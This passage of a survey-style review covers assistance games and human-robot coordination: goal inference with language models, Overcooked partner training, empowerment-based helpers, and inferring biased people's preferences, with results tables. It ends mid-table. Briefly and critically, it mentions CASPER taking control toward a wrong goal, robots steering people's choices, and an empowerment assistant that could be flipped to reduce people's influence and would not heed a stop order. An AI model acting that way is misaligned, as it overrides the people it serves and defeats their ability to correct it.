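They tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two simulated apartments that the network hadn't seen in training. They measured speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, enough to cut a 100-step task to 44 steps. NOPA came closer to this than any other method, including one that planned for the network's most likely goal. Its lead over that method was larger when the network was less accurate because it had trained on only 300 examples instead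 of 6,000.

The single-goal method also lacked NOPA's check against the person's actions, so not all of NOPA's lead comes from considering several goals. NOPA also beat a method that used the same hypotheses but took whichever first action was most common among their plans. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that looking for shared subgoals helps.

Ten people then played the person's role in ten of the tasks. NOPA again did better than helping with the most likely goal, which did better than helping with a random one. *MindZero* (2026) reuses the planner with a newer method of goal inference on the same set of tasks.

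### Language models that propose the goals

In CLIPS, the language model only scores sentences. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 also use a language model to propose possible goals, so designers don't have to list them in advance. These systems differ in how they use the proposed goals.

Some systems commit to a single goal, like the robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*. A language model repeatedly proposes goals, such as "open the oven", and each goal's initial weight is its share of the proposals. CASPER, a competing system from 2025, also commits to one goal, and it often took control to pursue the wrong one.

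In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) asked open-weight language models to name all of a user's goals, given an incomplete list and the plan the user had in mind. Each model gave one answer. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the missing goals in problems about rovers but only 44% in problems about stacking blocks. No model asked a question first, although the prompt did call for an answer. Questioning a simulated user greatly improved their results on some types of problem.

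*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a system that tracks several possible sets of goals using only conversation. The goals can change as people talk, for example from "buy cake ingredients" to "vanilla cake for 12" with no dairy. A language model compares candidate sets two at a time, and GOOD ranks them by how often they win. It acts on the likely sets and can ask about the others. The win rates don't add up to 1, so an assistant couldn't use them directly as probabilities to calculate expected cost.

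In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking always found the right answer when it was among the candidates, while asking a model directly for the most likely one succeeded about 60% of the time. Ranking helps little if the true goal is not among the candidates, and when the system had to generate them itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for the other methods.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot build a structure together, each seeing only their own target view of it. A language model predicts what the person would do for each of four possible targets, compares this with what the person did and said, and passes the resulting probabilities to the planner. In a pilot with five people, the task took 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot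 kept no estimate of the person's target. The planner is also a language model, so it is not guaranteed to weigh the targets by their probabilities.

The closest successor to CLIPS is BALI, a cooking robot that Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues describe in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025). The person says something like "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts cooking. A language model lists plausible dishes, and the robot scores each action by adding up its relevance to all of them and to the stated preferences. Ghose and colleagues compared BALI with other methods in 967 simulated sessions, without giving the robots a list of possible recipes.

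| Method | Time steps with the right dish ranked first | Unnecessary steps by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.75 |
| GOOD, acting on its likeliest goal | 56.7% | 13.44 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.90 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 4.10 |

BALI without questions ranked the right dish first about as often as GOOD did, but made fewer than half as many mistakes. This is probably partly because BALI adds up relevance over several dishes, but it also plans a few steps ahead and uses the person's actions, which GOOD doesn't. BALI's advantage over using actions alone was much smaller when the robots had a list of the 30 recipes. It took 1.92 unnecessary steps, compared with 2.12 for the method that steers toward critical decision points.

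BALI asks a question when its uncertainty about the dish exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the last question. It averaged about two questions per session, and it chooses the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. This rule doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the robot does, so in the kitchen example BALI might waste a question on whether the dish is soup or pasta.

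## Cooking together: training with many kinds of partner

CLIPS and BALI infer what the person might want. In the cooking game Overcooked, both players already know the objective, which is to deliver as many soups as possible, but the assistant doesn't know how its partner will play. Researchers usually prepare it for a range of human policies by having it practise with many simulated partners.

### Agents that play well only with themselves

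Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. The five original kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks get in each other's way, in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

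Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, practising against copies of themselves. This works well in games like Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a program chooses a branch that would be worth 8 points if its partner then made the best move. The partner makes a different move, and both get 1 point, the worst possible result.

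Copies can also settle on conventions that nobody else would understand. In the card game Hanabi, programs that trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

To test this in Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained one imitation model on half of the data and a second on the other half. The second model then stood in for a person in test games of 400 steps. Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but far worse with the second model, and they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. An agent that had learned to play well with the first model did much better. In assistance-game terms, it had learned an approximate best response to a fixed human model.

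The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The agent trained with a human model scored higher in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some. A planning algorithm was more sensitive to errors in the model. It did well when it had an exact model of the stand-in's behavior, but it could do much worse with the first imitation model, because the two cooks got stuck.

### Partners with hidden tastes

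Recording people in every new kitchen takes a lot of work. An earlier method, fictitious co-play, avoids this by training many self-play agents separately and saving both the finished agents and some less skilled versions from partway through training. The assistant then practises with all of these partners. They differ in skill and conventions, but they all learned to maximise the game's score.

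*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what this leaves out. In its kitchen Distant Tomato, three onions or three tomatoes make a soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner produced by fictitious co-play cooked only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the assistant ruined the soup by adding onions. The assistant had the same problem as the helper whose list of dishes didn't include an omelette.

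Their method, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each simulated partner a secret reward:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records whether an event happened, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is a randomly chosen weight. For example, a partner with a weight of 3 for picking up tomatoes, −3 for picking up onions and 1 for delivering soup would probably cook tomato soup despite the longer walk. A partner whose only positive weight is for putting dishes on counters would cover the counters with dishes.

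The training has three stages:

1. For each set of weights, two agents learn together. One maximises the secret reward and the other maximises the game's score.
2. The researchers keep the partners whose event counts differ most from one another, and add partners that learned to maximise the game's score. The final pool has 36 partners, half of each kind.
3. The assistant plays with partners drawn at random from the pool and learns to maximise the game's score with all of them. It isn't told which partner it has.

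The assistant has to recognise its partner from the game so far. Its training rewards it for the whole game, so it can learn to take an early action that reveals the partner's habits if knowing them helps later. QMDP can't do this, because it assumes the uncertainty will disappear after the next step.

But the assistant never tries to earn the partner's hidden reward. It helps with tomato soup because, with that partner, tomato soup scores points. If a partner is rewarded for putting dishes on counters, the assistant learns to work around the dishes while delivering soups. In an assistance game, the robot would share the person's reward, so it might put dishes on counters too.

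Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere is enough to satisfy it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that randomly weighting a short list of events will produce partners who resemble real people.

The tests with scripted partners, which the assistant hadn't met in training, are more informative. The table gives the average score per game.

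| Scripted partner | Best of three earlier methods | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Only puts tomatoes in the pot (Distant Tomato) | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Puts in tomatoes half the time, delivers soup the other half (Distant Tomato) | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Only puts tomatoes in the pot (Many Orders) | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| Puts dishes on the counters (Counter Circuit) | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Puts onions on the counters (Coordination Ring) | 124.0 | 121.2 |

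The gain was largest where the earlier methods had never trained with a partner who cooked tomatoes, and there was no gain in the last row. When paired with models of human players, the method also did no better than the best earlier method in two of three onion-only kitchens.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the assistants by helpfulness, clearly preferring the new one. They then tried to score as many points as possible. In Many Orders, which has three pots, they averaged 383 points with the new assistant and at most 324 with the others, which tended to ignore the middle pot. In Distant Tomato, the new assistant was the only one that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some. People who preferred onions scored about the same with all four assistants.

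### Consistent habits

A person may have habits that none of the listed events describe, such as always walking around a counter the same way. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has taken route A to work on each of the last four days, although route B is the shortest. If the reward is known to depend only on the length of the walk, a Boltzmann-rational model still predicts route B on day five, because it treats each day's choice as a separate random mistake.

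Their model assumes instead that the person chose a whole policy at the start and has kept to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. With β at 1, a policy expected to earn 3 fewer points than another starts out about 20 times less likely. Each observed action then raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it. This is Bayes' rule again, with the policy as the hidden variable and the reward known.

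Suppose there are two equally long ways around a counter. Boltzmann rationality gives each a probability of one half every time, whatever the person did before. The new model starts at one half too, but it learns from counts, like Fern and colleagues' door-opening assistant. Laidlaw and Dragan give the first guess a weight of only 0.2 for each action, so after one trip to the right, the probability of going right again is

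(0.2 + 1) / (0.4 + 1) = 0.86

Overcooked allows far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the state of the game and a set of random numbers as input. The numbers stay the same throughout a game, so each set produces one consistent player. The training rewards the network for producing players that score well and differ from one another. A second network is then trained on thousands of their games to predict a player's next action from everything that player has done so far.

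They tested this on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people in three kitchens. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens, even though it had not trained on any human games. One player repeatedly made the same inefficient move in the same situation, and the model learned to expect it within a game of less than three minutes.

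The evidence that this helps an assistant is weaker. Assistants trained with these simulated players did better than those trained with Boltzmann-rational ones, but their test partner was again an imitation model. Giving the assistant a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, so most of the gain must have come from practising with better partners. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train. The test partner may also have had few habits to learn, since it imitated several people at once.

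The two methods prepare an assistant for different kinds of people. Hidden-utility self-play can simulate a partner who plays badly by the game's standards because they want something else, as long as the designers listed the relevant events. The policy distribution needs no such list and can represent any consistent habit, but it gives little probability to habits that lose many points. For example, it would initially assign a very low probability to someone who insists on tomatoes in Distant Tomato.

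### Learning from the last few games

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the partners that hidden-utility self-play produces, each of which comes with an agent that learned to play well with it. CooT is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it learns to predict what that agent would do from the current situation and a record of up to five recent games with the same partner. With a new partner, the record starts empty and fills up as they play, while CooT's weights stay fixed. CooT never estimates the partner's secret reward.

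The table gives average scores with new partners over 50 consecutive games. The imitation agent learned from the same examples as CooT but had no record of past play.

| Kitchen | Imitation | Hidden-utility self-play | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 21.4 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 134.0 | 129.5 |
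| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 55.0 | 101.9 |
| Average | 50.8 | 56.2 | 68.8 |

CooT's average lead over hidden-utility self-play is 12.6 points, but only 4.0 excluding the Bothway Coordination kitchen. Plain imitation did almost as well as CooT in that kitchen, so adapting to the partner can explain little of the gain there. The record seems more useful when there are several recipes, where CooT scored five times as much as plain imitation. The test partners' rewards came from the same kind of random weights as the training partners', so the results show more about how CooT handles new individuals than about how it handles new kinds of people.

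In a study set in the Coordination Ring kitchen, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each assistant. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT, 53.0 with the next best assistant and 40.5 with hidden-utility self-play, and half of them chose CooT as the best partner. Yu and colleagues had found no clear difference between hidden-utility self-play and its rivals in this kitchen, but in this study it came last, behind even the imitation agent. Such rankings evidently depend a lot on how researchers train the assistants and run the study.

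CooT also adapted when Wang and colleagues swapped one simulated partner for another with different tastes, taking between one and six games to recover. That is quicker than retraining, but a person who wants help with a single meal would have finished before CooT adapted. Performance fell when the record of past games covered more than five, which Wang and colleagues think happened because the older games were out of date.

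An assistant can also learn about its partner by predicting what will happen next. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to scratch an itch for simulated people with limited movement. The robot couldn't see where the itch was. It learned to summarise the interaction so far in a few numbers that could be used to predict the person's next movement. With a new simulated person, the robot gets no reward signal, but it can still check its predictions and adjust its network when they are wrong. This worked better than the earlier methods the researchers tried, even when the itch was on a part of the person's arm that wasn't used in training.

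So far each assistant has trained in the kitchen where it is tested, or one much like it. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the partners and the kitchens, and also train the assistant to predict the next state of the game. This assistant had not trained in any of the original five kitchens, but in two of them 73 people scored higher with it than with any of five other assistants, four of which had trained in those exact kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the assistants that had trained in only one kitchen failed almost completely.

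### Steering people toward a revealing choice

All of these assistants learn from whatever the partner happens to do. The cooking robot that Ghose and colleagues described in 2026 instead tries to bring about critical decision points, where people with different goals would act differently. It measures how revealing a situation s is by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ_(i<j) D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s))

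Here π_i gives the probability of each action for a person with goal i, averaged over the different ways of pursuing that goal, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the earlier kitchen example, the cook chops first with probability 0.8 for salad and 0.6 for soup or pasta. If D is the difference between those probabilities, the score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. When the cook reaches the point of possibly filling the kettle, the probability of filling it is 0.1 for salad and 0.9 for soup or pasta, so the score is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6. A helper could make the cook reach that point sooner by doing the chopping itself.

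The robot looks up to four moves ahead for actions that suit many dishes and lead to such a moment. In simulation, its first correct guess usually came in the first third of the task. A version that ignored the history of the task combined items that never appear in the same recipe, such as a glass and a mixing spoon, and added 9.46 steps on average, compared with 0.70 for the version that used it.

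Those 0.70 steps are the only disadvantage to the person that the simulations measured, but there are others. The robot takes the general-purpose jobs, which leaves the person with the specific ones. Ghose and colleagues assume that every step takes the same time whoever does it, but somebody with weak hands might prefer to fetch a spoon and let the robot pour. The person also has less freedom to choose the order of the work and has to commit to a dish sooner. The model doesn't allow waiting, mistakes or changes of mind, so it can't represent someone who hasn't decided yet.

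Nobody has measured whether people find this steering tiring or annoying, since the only human partner was one of the researchers. Some users disliked a robot arm that seemed to have a mind of its own, which suggests that some people would dislike being steered. Asking a question interrupts the person, but unlike steering, it tells them what the robot is trying to learn and lets them decline to answer. Ghose and colleagues use the same method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person is trying to conceal a goal. Their robot caught a hider controlled by a researcher in 27 steps on average, compared with 51 and 66 for two simpler strategies.

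### Helping without inferring a goal

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid the question of what the person wants. Their assistant tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is how much the person's actions affect what happens later:

I(a_H; s⁺ | s) = E[log (P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s))]

The current state is s, the person's action is a_H, and s⁺ is the state at some later time. The ratio compares how well one can predict the future with and without knowing the person's action. If the action makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

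Suppose a cook is equally likely to reach for the lettuce or the kettle, and both are in locked cupboards. The kitchen stays the same either way, so the cook's empowerment is zero. If the helper unlocks both cupboards, the kitchen's state soon afterward will depend on which item the cook reached for. Knowing the action then doubles the probability of predicting that state correctly, from one half to 1, so empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The helper doesn't need to know the dish or have a list of dishes.

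To estimate this quantity, the method trains neural networks to pick the state that actually followed out of a set of alternatives. They do this once with the person's action as an input and once without it. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores, and the assistant learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. It can do this by observing the person's actions, without needing to work out the reasons for them.

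The test partner in Overcooked was another model that imitates people.

| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but the other methods were weak. The assistant that inferred a reward did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the table doesn't show that empowerment is better than inferring the reward well. If a soup is worth 20 points, as in the original game, 8.4 points is less than half a soup per game.

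One recorded game shows how influence and usefulness can differ. The assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the person's lead. An assistant trying to deliver soup quickly might have filled the nearly full pot instead.

They argue that the method avoids some of the problems of misspecified rewards, and it does remove one source of error, since a cook who wants an omelette benefits from unlocked cupboards even if nobody thought to list omelettes. But the assistant's own objective can still differ from what the person wants. In the locked-cupboard example, unlocking only the kettle scores 1 bit for that choice, the same as unlocking both, because an unchanged kitchen shows that the cook reached for the lettuce. The assistant can therefore get the same score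 while leaving the cook unable to make the salad.

People also often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that optimized only for the range of possible futures might discourage them from having the child.

They do prove a link between empowerment and reward. For a Boltzmann-rational person and a sufficiently long view of the future,

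average reward ≥ (e / β) · √(empowerment)

The average gives equal weight to every possible reward function, so wanting onions all over the counters counts as much as wanting a bowl of soup. Real people's goals are far from evenly distributed, and a high average can still include poor help for a particular person. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached eventually.

The designers also have to decide whose influence counts. With two people in a kitchen, clearing the counter for one may block the other. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that reduces a person's influence, which someone could use against political opponents. The sign could also be reversed by accident, as in Carey's example. Because the assistant has no uncertainty about its objective, it would have no reason to treat an order to stop as evidence that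 something was wrong.

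## Helping people who are biased or still learning what they like

If a cook burns the onions every evening, a helper could conclude that the cook likes them burnt or misjudges how long they take. The helper should leave the pan alone in the first case and turn down the heat in the second, but the cook behaves the same way in both.

The Boltzmann formula treats human mistakes as random, but many are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes too late. A system that allows only for random mistakes might infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

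### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π.

Any reward function can provably explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof picks a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. More varied observations, which helped to infer the taxi drivers' costs, don't help here, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

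Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, but that doesn't work here either. For any planner p, define a reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who pursues an objective R acts identically to a person who wants the opposite of R but always makes the worst choice. For example, a cook who always makes salad and never soup may prefer salad, or may prefer soup and always choose badly.

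| Reward for salad | Reward for soup | How the cook chooses | What a helper should make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Salad |
| −5 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Soup |
| 0 | 0 | Makes salad whatever the rewards | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The second row adds only a couple of minus signs to the first, so the two are about equally simple. The third row is close to the shortest explanation possible, since it contains the behaviour and almost nothing else. A sensible account of a real person would also have to include the strength of each bias. For example, in one experiment irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that such details make the sensible account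 longer than the one in the third row. The result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on that argument, but it assumes a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

Their poker example is more realistic. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and judges from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the two cards. Reading Alice's thoughts could reveal her motive, but only to somebody who already knew which thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

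People often agree when they judge each other's goals and rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions weak enough to be plausible. They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The reversed planner also satisfies this assumption, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

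They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by small rewards nearby. Half the kinds also made random slips. A neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations how each kind planned, and the system then inferred the rewards. The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards.

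| How the system models the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Network that imitates a perfect planner | 67% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational planner | 80% |
| Network trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Network that starts as a perfect planner, then adapts | 86% |
| Network that starts from nothing | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 72% |

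The network that started from scratch predicted people's actions best. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started as a perfect planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so a designer who judged these systems by their predictions would choose the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning people's biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. This holds for people who make no random slips. The exact planner earned 98% when these people planned perfectly and at least 87% when they were biased. But it earned only 9% with two of the kinds of people who did make slips, which is why its average is below those of both adaptive networks.

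A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't infer their preferences from the choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can learn what they want.

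### When the person is still finding out

People can also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who has to try things to find out. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and has to balance trying new ones against repeating the best so far.

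Imagine a cook trying out four sauces with a helper. In each round:

1. The cook asks for a sauce, based on how earlier ones tasted.
2. The helper serves that sauce or a different one.
3. The cook tastes it. The helper never learns directly whether the cook liked it.

If the cook already knew which sauce was best and only sometimes asked for the wrong one, the helper could serve whichever sauce the cook had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected loss then stays finite however long the game lasts.

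The same rule can fail with a cook who is still learning. Suppose one sauce is reliably acceptable and another is usually better, but the first taste of the better one happens to be bad. The cook stops asking for it, so the helper stops serving it, and neither learns that it is usually better.

To avoid this, the helper can serve every sauce from time to time without being asked, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise serve the one requested most often. The average loss per round then shrinks to zero if the cook asks most often for the sauce that has tasted best on average so far. The unrequested servings make up for the cook's lack of experimentation, and serving the most requested sauce the rest of the time filters out the cook's random requests.

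### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

A simple strategy is to ask for the same sauce again after a good taste and a random other one after a bad taste. This is a poor strategy for somebody alone. With two sauces that taste good 90% and 50% of the time, the cook would keep choosing the worse one in a sixth of rounds indefinitely, because even the better one sometimes tastes bad.

But the helper can work out from these requests exactly how the last sauce tasted. It can then follow the best known strategy for the bandit problem, as if it had tasted the sauces itself. A more careful learner wouldn't give up a favourite after one bad taste, so the request would stay the same and the helper wouldn't know that the sauce had tasted bad.

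Chan and colleagues also prove a general limit. To choose the best of N options with an error rate of at most f, the helper must get at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information from the person's requests. For four sauces and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. In their simulations, people whose first five requests carried more information about the best option lost less reward when they had help (a correlation of −0.82).

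The simulations had four options and 50 rounds, and each try earned a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward, depending on what the robot assumed about the person.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows what they like | Robot assumes the first row's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.1 | −4.0 | +2.1 |
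| Repeats after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.8 | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with some randomness | +2.4 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.7 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

With a robot's help, the person who switched after every failure finished only 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option. The best learner without help was 3.2 points short. That learner did slightly worse with a robot, although an ideal robot would not have interfered. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to their approximate training method.

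When the robot assumed that people already know what they like, four of the five kinds of learner did worse than with no help. In a separate test, a robot with this assumption watched each kind of learner make five choices. For three of the five kinds, it then gave the true rewards a lower probability than it had at the start. Using the wrong model of how a person learns was often less harmful than assuming the person had nothing to learn, and the model in the first row helped all four imperfect learners.

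The robot's behaviour also changed when it had to choose between acting and letting the person act. It first tried the options so that the person could experience them, then watched what the person chose, and finally repeated the apparent favourite. A robot that expected the person to already know what they liked skipped the first stage.

In a retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls this probably the simplest version of an assistance game in which the person is learning about their own rewards. The options don't affect each other and their average rewards never change, so the model can't represent a cook who gets tired of a sauce. All the people were simulated, and few researchers have built on the work. By 2022, the usual way to learn from human preferences was to train a reward model on them and optimise it. In that approach, no person acts alongside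 the system, and nothing accounts for people being unsure what they want.

### An adviser that infers tastes and biases together

In the bandit experiments, the robot used one fixed model of how the person chose. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an adviser that infers both how the person chooses and what their goal is. It suggests an action, the person accepts it or does something else, and the adviser updates the probability of every combination of reward function and bias.

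One task is to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half the simulated people have an *anchoring bias*, which means they refuse to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a person rejects a museum 2 km away, the adviser has to work out whether they dislike the museum or rejected it because of the distance.

Suppose that liking museums and having the bias are independent, each with probability one half. A person without the bias accepts a museum with probability 0.9 if they like museums and 0.1 if they don't. After the rejection, an adviser that assumes nobody is biased lowers the probability that the person likes museums to 10%. An adviser that allows for the bias lowers it only to 37%, so it still has reason to suggest a museum close to the route. If the person accepts that one, the first adviser's probability that they like museums returns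 to 50%. The second adviser becomes 84% sure that they like museums and 85% sure that they have the bias, so it can extend the trip in small steps.

To plan, the adviser repeatedly draws one combination of reward and bias from its current beliefs and simulates how a person with that combination would respond to a sequence of suggestions. It groups the simulations by the person's responses, so that each suggestion can depend on the response to the last. Unlike with QMDP, the adviser can choose a suggestion for what the response will reveal about the person.

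In simulation, from the 18th interaction onward, the adviser's trips were significantly better than those of four alternatives, including systems that first learned the person's preferences and then planned the trip for them. The adviser also did better than versions that assumed everyone was biased or that no one was, but only after 11 interactions. Before that, there were enough attractive sights nearby that the bias didn't matter.

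The second task is deciding how much of each of three products to make when demand is uncertain. The simulated people plan for a single demand figure, which optimists set too high and pessimists too low.

| Adviser | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Assumes everybody is pessimistic | 173.3 |
| Assumes everybody is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Infers the bias | 185.5 |
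| Full automation with the true reward function | 187.6 |

Inferring the person's bias improved the result by a significant 10 points over assuming they had none. But advice that assumed no bias already achieved 84% of the total improvement, so most of the benefit came from having a competent adviser at all.

### Forgetful people and costly suggestions

A choice that looks irrational can also be a sensible response to a false belief. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate people who forget. Each person looks at an object in one room, remembers it, then walks to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. At every step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, then makes the best choice they can with the memories that remain.

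At θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of being remembered for three more steps. Looking twice more before leaving raises the chance that at least one sighting is remembered to 37%. The simulated people lingered at this level of forgetting. At θ = 0.7 they went back to check, and at θ = 1 they guessed without looking.

The assistant knows the rewards in the maze and infers θ and the person's current memory. For each of 11 possible values of θ, it simulates many versions of what the person might remember and gives more weight to those that predict the person's next move. Its average error in θ had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was 0.009 after 100 steps. The true value was always one of the 11 candidates, which made the task easier.

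A second experiment let the assistant stay silent, remind the person of something they had seen, or recommend a move, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. It learned to leave people alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and recommendations to moderately forgetful people, often just before the turn. When θ was 0.9 or more, it mostly recommended moves, since the person would soon forget a reminder. The assistant adapted its help to the person's memory, but these patterns don't measure how much the help improved people's performance. The model also assumes that people always believe a reminder.

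*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a different limit, using a person's actions to estimate what they attend to. The researchers tested this on simulated drivers in real traffic scenes.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider people who reject a good suggestion because it is too hard to check, such as a sweeping rewrite of a computer program. Their model is

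P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · (gain − ρ · g(d))))

Here d is the size of the change, g(d) is the difficulty of checking it, ρ is how much that difficulty deters this person, and κ is how consistently they decide. In their illustration, the gain equals d, g(d) is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The person is then equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2. Their response to a change of about size 3 reveals the most about ρ, and they would accept such a change only about one time in six.

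An assistant that only makes suggestions people are likely to accept will be slow to learn what they can handle. In a simulated task where checking was difficult, a planner that looked two steps ahead and accounted for what it would learn reached the person's goal 52% of the time. A planner that made the same inferences but considered only the next step reached it 22% of the time. When checking was easier, looking ahead gave no advantage.

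### What a longer list of explanations buys

Suppose a helper tries to learn a cook's favourite dish by watching the cook for ten evenings. It expects the cook to fill the kettle with probability 0.1 when making salad and 0.9 when making soup. This cook always wants salad but likes tea, and fills the kettle on six evenings. The table shows the helper's final beliefs if it considers two, three or four explanations, all equally likely at first.

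| Explanation | Chance of filling the kettle | Two explanations | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants salad | 0.1 | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
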